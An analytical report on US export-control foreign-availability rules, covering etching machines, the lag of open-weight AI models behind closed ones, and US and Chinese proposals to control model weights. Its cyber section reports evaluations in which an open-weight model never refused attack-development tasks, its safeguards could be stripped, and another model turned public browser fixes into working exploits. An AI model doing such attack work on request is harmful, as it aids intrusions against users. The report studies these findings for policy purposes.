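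Under Secretary Eric Hirschhorn (2015) signed a positive determination on 4 February 2015, and BIS published it in the Federal Register (2015) on 9 February. The process took almost seven months from the claim and five from the start of the assessment, which was roughly what Part 768 requires. It was much faster than the assessments of the 1980s.

### The evidence for each criterion

Hirschhorn reported that the machines met all four of Part 768's criteria in a single sentence. The evidence that BIS published was thin.

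| Criterion | Published evidence | What BIS left out |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | A foundry in China was using a Chinese-made machine | The foundry's name and the number of other users |
| Non-US source | The manufacturer was Chinese | The manufacturer's name and the value of any American parts in its machines |
| Sufficient quantity | Nothing beyond the two visits | Production figures and the Chinese military's needs |
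| Comparable quality | The manufacturer's equipment met the entry's parameters, and a foundry was using a Chinese machine | The models compared, test results, reliability, and how far the Chinese machines exceeded the parameters |

BIS probably had better evidence than this. It had promised to protect confidential submissions, and other agencies would normally have supplied estimates of military need. But nobody outside the government could check the finding.

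The published case is weakest on quantity, because one manufacturer and one customer are little evidence of how many machines China could produce. The finding may still have been right, because only military needs count and armed forces use far fewer chips than phone makers do.

The omission of American parts may have mattered more. SEMI's statement suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the manufacturer BIS visited was AMEC. AMEC was a "validated end user", a company allowed to receive specified American items without an individual licence for each shipment. In October 2015 BIS added another item to AMEC's approved list (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, 2015). This raises the question of whether AMEC's etching machines depended on American parts, but doesn't prove that they did.

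### Removing the entry

BIS did not drop the licence requirement straight away, because the United States had committed itself to controlling everything on the Wassenaar list. BIS therefore gave the State Department a proposal to remove the entry from that list. In the meantime it created a partial exemption. From 21 May 2015, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), exporters could use a licence exception for civilian customers, called CIV, for the machines and the related software and technology. (In explaining the change, BIS wrote that the machines "no longer warrant CIV eligibility", which is the opposite of what the rule did.)

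At their December 2015 plenary, Wassenaar members agreed to remove the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) gives the foreign-availability determination as the reason. The case fit the Wassenaar criterion well because the supplier was Chinese. BIS removed the entry from the American control list on 20 September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's claim.

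### The controls that followed

In October 2022 BIS began controlling etching machines again, this time based on their destination. Even an old type of machine now needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. BIS's definition of advanced chips includes processors made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below and flash memory with at least 128 layers. A factory that made only older chips could generally still buy the machine without a licence.

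A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added new text to entry 3B001.c, which had been empty. The text took effect on 17 November 2023. BIS added machines for packaging chips in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

| Date | Type of etching | Main thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2016 | Anisotropic dry etching | Features of 65 nanometres or smaller, with variation of 10 per cent or less |
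| 2023 | Anisotropic dry etching | Pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements |
| 2023 | Anisotropic etching of insulating materials | The same power supply and valves, and features less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide |
| 2023 | Isotropic dry etching and wet processing | Removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon |
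| 2024 | Etching holes for vertical connections through a chip | Holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide, variation under 2 per cent, and a rate above 7 micrometres a minute |

The 2023 depth threshold is high. A machine meets it if it can etch a hole 90 nanometres wide and more than 2.7 micrometres deep.

The old entry covered only directional etching, while the 2023 entry also covers machines that etch sideways. The newest transistors have a gate that wraps all the way around the channel carrying the current. Manufacturers make room for the gate by etching away layers of silicon-germanium from the side, leaving the silicon between them intact.

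BIS also changed the kind of threshold it used. The old entry specified the size and evenness of the features a machine could make, while much of the new text specifies the machine's hardware. An exporter can easily count the temperature elements in a wafer holder, but a manufacturer can design around that number. A machine with 19 elements falls outside that part of the entry, although another part may still cover it.

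BIS said it had dropped the old control because countries outside Wassenaar could supply the machines, whereas the "atomically precise" equipment in the new entry came only from Wassenaar members. It published no assessment to support this. One company had commented that older chipmaking equipment was already widely available in China, so restricting it would fail even if allies joined. BIS replied only that it gave priority to working with other governments.

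The new entry applies to China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS imposed it before Wassenaar agreed to anything similar. The December 2024 rule also extended American jurisdiction, with exceptions, to foreign-made machines of the listed kinds that contained an American chip, however little the chip was worth. BIS was thus trying to reduce foreign availability by bringing foreign suppliers under its rules.

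Some members of Congress wanted to go further. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would originally have banned sales to any buyer in China of cryogenic etching machines, which chill the wafer, for both advanced and legacy chips, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Equipment suppliers objected, and a revised version dropped the China-wide ban on these machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that BIS already had restrictions on selling them to advanced factories, so the concession was fairly small. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

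### Chinese toolmakers' market share

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that Chinese companies' share of the world market for dry etching machines rose from about 2 per cent in 2019 to 11 per cent in 2024. AMEC and another Chinese company, NAURA, each had around 5 per cent. American companies lost four percentage points but still had 59 per cent, and Japanese companies had 29 per cent. The market was worth about $18.5 billion in 2024, so the Chinese share was worth roughly $2 billion.

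These figures are based mainly on revenue that companies reported themselves, and CSET warns against using them to judge what a company's machines can do. They also don't divide the market into older and newer grades, so AMEC could have gained its share by selling many machines for older chips, a few for advanced ones, or a mixture.

### Availability at one grade and dependence at the next

The 2015 finding and the 2023 controls are compatible. BIS found that China could make machines that met a 65-nanometre threshold, and it later controlled machines meant for much more advanced chips. It still required no licence for most sales of older machines to older factories. A defender of the finding can say that the controls shifted to more advanced machines as the technology improved, as they did for computers in the 1990s.

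In 2015 BIS proposed deleting the entry rather than moving the boundary between controlled and uncontrolled machines. Deletion removed the control on the best American machines as well as on those that China could match. Part 768's rule on similar items did not require BIS to decontrol the better machines. Deletion was reasonable if the Chinese machines were close to the best American ones, but BIS never published how close they were.

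Governments could have raised the threshold instead. The American rule that created the exemption for etching machines in May 2015 also carried out a Wassenaar decision to change one threshold for lithography machines from 95 to 45 nanometres. That freed some older lithography machines and kept the newer ones under control. A similar change for etching would have let governments recognise China's progress without assuming that it would continue.

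Later events suggest that China's ability to make one grade of machine was a poor guide to when it could make the next grade. If BIS was right in 2023, Chinese companies still could not supply the most precise machines eight years after the finding. BIS also seems to have thought that Chinese toolmakers still relied on foreign parts, even for some older equipment. It required licences to send listed American items to companies in China that would use them to develop or make chipmaking machines, because a stronger Chinese industry would "erode" its other controls. The Chinese source that BIS found in 2015 may therefore have relied more on foreign parts than the finding implied.

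It is much less clear that keeping the old control would have held China back, since BIS could have kept approving sales. Stricter licensing might also have pushed Chinese factories towards domestic machines sooner. While American companies could sell their machines freely, Chinese factories had less reason to risk buying AMEC's, and in 2019 Chinese manufacturers still had only about 2 per cent of the world market. CSET thinks the later American and allied controls almost certainly increased demand for Chinese equipment, although Chinese toolmakers were also receiving large state investments at the time.

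## Open-weight AI models: how soon a capability becomes available and what it costs to copy

BIS officials had to visit a factory in China to confirm that the country could make a comparable etching machine. Checking a foreign open-weight model is much easier, because officials can download and run it themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which like BIS is part of the US Commerce Department, now does this regularly.

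It is harder to tell how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The usual measure is the availability lag, the time between a capability first appearing in any model and first appearing in an open-weight model. Estimates from 2026 put the lag in general ability at about two to eight months, depending on the model and the tests.

### The main releases of 2026

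Three Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, released most of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, CAISI and the developers themselves give these dates:

| Model | Developer | When the weights became public |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 11 February |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April |
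| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Due by 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Between mid-August and mid-October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December |

DeepSeek also had a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on the leaderboards by late October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

Some developers sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights within eleven days. Z.ai took longer with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, only selected security partners could use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the weights to finish safety work. Moonshot deliberately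 limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

The supply of open-weight models depends on a few companies that could decide to publish less, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A government that lifts a control because of a published model can therefore count on that model remaining available, though it can't be sure that anyone will publish the next one.

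### How evaluators measure the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was about three months. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. For each day in the 2026 period, its researchers identified the best open-weight model available. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days between the two dates.

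The result depends heavily on what "not significantly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. They used a generous standard, treating an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these trials. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

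CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that each model has an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April by estimating the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the benchmark results. It chose the benchmarks before it had any results, and some used non-public questions. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed to match models only about two months older.

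On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

GLM-5.2 did better two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its general ability close to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and matches it with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can finish instead of benchmark scores. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

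The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, gives a shorter lag for the best Chinese model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a progress index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to find the first public closed model to reach each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Raschka gave no margin of error.

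All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders could test. AI companies also have stronger unreleased models, so open-weight models lag behind the best existing model by more than any of these estimates.

Trend lines are even less reliable than the estimates themselves. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a line through one index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured it at 93 days on a related index. Dborin himself doubted the forecast, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the lag moves in cycles, in which a closed lab pulls ahead with an advance and its rivals then work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open-weight models caught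 up twice as fast in each cycle as in the one before. If they are right, an estimate made just after a big closed release will show a longer lag than one made a few months later.

### Cyber and biology

In the summer of 2026, open-weight models' lag in cyberattack skills was about the same as their lag in general ability, or a little shorter. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier.

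Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. In 2025 it had measured lags of six to ten months.

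Closed models had already pulled ahead again by then. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compares Kimi K3 with the best American models on the same simulated network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. In another test, using 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

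By October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was ahead of leading American models at finding known flaws but behind two of them at turning flaws into attacks.

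An open-weight model that is six months behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's researchers had given the model fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The lag helps defenders only if they repair their systems faster than open-weight models improve.

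Much less is known about biology, and none of these evaluators gives a separate lag for it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions, but it measured how willingly and fully the model answered, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. The Center for a New American Security gives one figure on ability, in a report that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6 per cent. That suggests useful knowledge was already downloadable by then, but the score doesn't measure how far R1 was behind the closed models or how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

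### Training compute for the same ability

The availability lag measures how long copying takes. Its cost depends partly on training compute, and developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less of it. They use better data, better model designs and better training methods. Epoch AI's database gives a rough idea of the speed:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI score |
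|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The two DeepSeek models are the clearest comparison because the same company trained both. In a year, DeepSeek raised its score by 13 points with only about a quarter more compute.

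DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was trained with less than a sixth of the compute. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell steadily over that time, it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. This estimate is weak because it relies on one pair of models. It also doesn't account for DeepSeek-V3's better score, which would raise the rate, or for the possibility that OpenAI trained GPT-4 inefficiently even by 2023 standards, which would lower it.

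Now suppose that a control list covers every model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. If an ability needs C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

C / r^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r = 2.8 each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / 2.8², or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years. A developer could then train a model with that ability using about an eighth of the compute, and a control with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not apply. If r is 5, the ability will need 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two years.

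A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4, made by the American company xAI, but missed Kimi K2.5, which got about the same score six months later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. It would probably have missed GPT-5 too, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Even so, training compute looks like a poor guide to what a model can do, especially when the models come from different companies.

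If a government lowered the compute threshold every year to keep up, it would have to watch more and more developers, because more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP than 10^26.

These figures cover only training the finished model. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. A follower probably spends less on experiments, because it already knows the capability is possible and often has a good idea of how the leader achieved it. It also may not need to train a new model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model already trained on a large amount of general data.

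### What distillation costs and where it stops working

Distillation can make copying even cheaper. The copier sends many prompts to another company's model, throws out the bad answers, and trains on the rest.

The answers themselves don't cost much. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task on a group of cyber tasks that it always solved. At that price, 100,000 worked solutions of similar length would cost about $1.5 million, and answers to easier questions would cost far less. Z.ai, which was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, could easily afford that.

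The copier still needs a capable model to train and the chips to train it on. It also can't distil a model that the owner keeps private, so a closed lab can delay copying by delaying release. The copy learns only from answers to the prompts the copier sends, and may do badly on unfamiliar work. Companies that sell access can look for suspicious accounts and block them, or hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to a copier.

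Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation. In a joint report in November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Both explanations could be true. Cloutier and colleagues say distillation speeds up copying, but they also think rivals reverse-engineer the main advances.

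If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, American companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their models' outputs better, but this would achieve much less if the developers rely mostly on their own research.

### The hardware needed to run a copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up about 3 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need about 22 of them. Few individuals have that many chips, but a government or a medium-sized company could buy or rent them.

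Users can reduce the memory requirement by storing each parameter less precisely. CAISI halved it for GLM-5.2 by using one byte per parameter instead of two, and confirmed that this didn't significantly reduce the model's performance. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on 11 H200s, perhaps with some loss of quality.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the best models. So a capability reaches owners of large servers after perhaps three to eight months, and hobbyists within about a year.

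Open-weight models are often cheap to use as well. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, which may not match the actual cost of the computing. They also compare attempts of equal length, and V4 Pro did not get as far. The gap is narrower against smaller, cheaper American models. Across seven benchmarks, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost anywhere from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini.

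### Applying the US criteria to GLM-5.2

If an American company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model, it might claim under Part 768 that GLM-5.2 makes the control pointless. GLM-5.2 is a good test case because CAISI has examined it closely.

The company could easily show that GLM-5.2 is available in fact, whereas claimants in earlier cases had to rely on evidence from brochures and trade fairs. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on servers it controlled.

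Z.ai is based in Beijing, so GLM-5.2 also seems to come from a non-US source. The US government could presumably order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove the files, but Z.ai could put them on a server in China. The House committee's finding complicates this criterion, because if Z.ai did train GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models, the United States contributed to it, as it does to a foreign machine that contains American parts. But the United States can't cut off the supply of GLM-5.2 by withholding those outputs, since the model works without more of them. Blocking distillation could weaken only Z.ai's future models.

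Amazon's Ergo would fail this criterion, although a foreign army can download it just as easily. Commerce officials made the same complaint about American computers in the 1990s.

Copies of GLM-5.2's weights cost almost nothing, so whether there is enough of the model for the target's military needs depends on computing power. At AISI's price of $46 an attempt, $1 million would pay for more than 21,000 long attempts on a simulated network, which is plenty for a small hacking unit. An army that wanted millions of copies running around the clock would need many more chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States. The chip supply may therefore determine whether China can run enough copies. Exporting an American model would not give China more chips,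 so it would add to China's military potential only if the model were better or more efficient than GLM-5.2, which is a question of quality.

### Comparable quality and the limits of benchmarks

Part 768 requires the foreign product to have the characteristics that the control list specifies. If the list specified training compute, GLM-5.2 could fail this test because Z.ai had trained it efficiently, even if it could do everything the American model could. A compute threshold would make foreign availability harder to prove as foreign developers became more efficient.

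The other difficulty is deciding which tests count. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models, and the scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
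| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Developing attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

GLM-5.2 does as well as Opus 4.8 on the science questions but is far behind it on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote itself. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

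Many researchers think that public benchmarks make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI sees the same pattern and suspects that developers of open-weight models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. When Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the best closed models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but according to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight models struggled even with that.

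Others argue that the models are close to the frontier, at least for ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley praised GLM-5.2, when it came out, for matching models like Opus 4.8 on agent tasks. The House committee, which has no reason to overstate the quality of Chinese models, found them widely used across the American economy and attributed this partly to their near-frontier performance. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underrate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

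The tests may understate what an attacker could do with an open-weight model for another reason. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 did not refuse to help with any of ten attack-development tasks, and anyone who runs it on their own machines can remove whatever safeguards it has. An attacker may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2 than from a better American model that refuses. That would change if the American company exported its model's weights, because the buyer could remove the safeguards from that model too.

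The evidence that public benchmarks overstate parity seems strong, particularly for long or unfamiliar tasks. But a model that is worse overall may still be good enough for the use that worries the government. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, so it would be a reasonable substitute for that model but a poor one for Mythos Preview. A foreign availability claim based on GLM-5.2 should therefore succeed against a control on models of GPT-5.2's level but fail against a control that covers only models as strong as Mythos Preview.

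## Two attempts to list AI model weights: the United States in 2025 and China in 2026

An American exporter who wanted to use GLM-5.2 to challenge a control would have to file a claim and persuade BIS that the two models were comparable. BIS added entry 4E091 to the American control list in January 2025. The entry would have made such claims unnecessary because it covered only models stronger than any that a developer had published. The Commerce Department abandoned it four months later, before anyone had to comply. In October 2026 China proposed its own listing of AI models, which also leaves out whatever is already public but treats new releases differently.

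### Entry 4E091

The entry for model weights was a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* says the rule sorted countries into tiers, capping computing power for those in the middle and completely barring China and others at the bottom. A rival that couldn't buy the chips might still steal a finished model, and CSIS lists the theft of weights among the gaps BIS was trying to close.

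An exporter needed a licence for a model's weights only if all of these conditions held:

- the developer had trained the model with at least 10^26 FLOP
- nobody had published the weights
- the model was more powerful than the strongest open-weight model

The requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries. According to Caixin Global (2025), it also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips. A company in Singapore that had trained a large private model on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to China. BIS had no obvious way to detect the copying of a file between two foreign computers, so this part of the rule did badly on the controllability test.

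The compute threshold was the same as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report their largest training runs. It was high for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models when BIS wrote the rule, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a model needed more than two and a half times that much compute to reach the threshold.

BIS left out published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the threat from them, at least for the time being. Another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep watching for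 risks that might change that conclusion. NTIA based this on marginal risk, the added danger from publishing a model given what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. This test is close to foreign availability, but it covers everyone who might misuse a model, including Americans.

The condition about the strongest open-weight model built into the entry an availability test that was easier to meet than the one in Part 768. The publisher's nationality didn't matter, so even an American model like Amazon's Ergo could have freed its closed competitors from the control. No assessment was needed either. Removing the old entry on etching machines took 26 months from SEMI's claim, while a closed model would have dropped out of 4E091 as soon as somebody published the weights of a stronger one. The control on any one model would have lasted about as long as the availability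 lag, which is a matter of months.

That assumes officials compared what the models could do. If they had compared training compute instead, the control would have lasted much longer. Suppose the entry had still been in force in January 2026, and xAI had wanted to export the weights of Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 had just matched Grok 4's score with about 1/86 of the training compute. If officials compared ability, Grok 4 would have been about to leave the control after six months, but if they compared compute, it would have stayed on the list until somebody published a model trained with as much compute.

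On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement staff not to apply it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of its requirements. The department argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections was specific to model weights. The department also didn't argue from foreign availability, although DeepSeek's release of R1 a week after BIS announced the rule would have supported that argument. Entry 4E091 provides little evidence on whether listing weights can work, because no company ever had to apply for a licence under it.

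### China's draft catalogue

China maintains a catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more, according to CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). CSET interprets the addition of battery-making technology in July 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. A government has less reason to worry about foreign availability when it lists technologies in which its own companies lead.

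On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), proposed jointly with the science ministry to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Nanfengchuang, explains that the draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP
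- at least 2 trillion parameters
- ability that ranks in the world's top ten

The draft can also cover a model of any size because of its training data. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, writes in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the ministries would restrict models trained on what China classes as "important data" and ban the export of models trained on "core data". Because of that affiliation, the article is a good guide to what officials want people to think of the draft.

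The ministries' draft would also restrict advanced AI agents, and it sets exact thresholds for them. By Rong's account, an exporter would need a licence for planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of the steps. Technology that can run at least 60 agents at once, within set limits on speed and consistency, would also need a licence. But an agent's success rate depends on the job. An agent that completes 95 per cent of the steps in booking a trip may complete only half of those in repairing a program. Without a standard set of jobs, two honest exporters could test the same agent and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

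| | US entry 4E091 (January 2025) | Chinese draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 FLOP, and the other conditions had to hold too | At least 10^26 FLOP is enough by itself |
| Size | No test | At least 2 trillion parameters is enough by itself |
| Ability | Only models above the strongest open-weight model | A place in the global top ten is enough by itself |
| Training data | No test | Restricts models trained on "important data" and bans export of those trained on "core data" |
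| Weights already public | Excluded | Excluded |
| First publication of weights | Excluded | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Access to a hosted model | Not covered | Excluded |

The draft seems partly intended to keep companies and know-how in China. Rong connects it with Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Under the draft, a change of ownership like this can count as a technology export. If the aim is to keep companies and know-how in China, the exclusion for public technology is less of a problem for the government, since publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal the training data, the methods or the failed experiments behind them.

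Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found no final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October, and it is unclear what the ministries have decided since comments closed on 15 November. One part of the announcement took effect at once and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology in the draft. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

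### Publishing new weights

Under either list, a developer can remove a model from control by publishing its weights. Under 4E091, an American company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software had a similarly odd effect on security researchers.

There are still good reasons for the exclusion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the Chinese limit, but Xinhua (2026) reported in July that the company had released the weights. No licence requirement could recover the copies that people abroad already have. Companies with a valuable lead also tend to keep their weights private for commercial reasons. But a government concerned about the spread of a capability should worry most about when a developer first publishes it, and 4E091 did not restrict that.

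The Chinese draft covers first publication because it excludes only technology that has already entered the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper. But the commerce ministry's spokesperson listed the open-sourcing of AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licensing, so a company could report a release and go ahead more or less immediately. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that models that are already open need no licence, while future releases would get one automatically.

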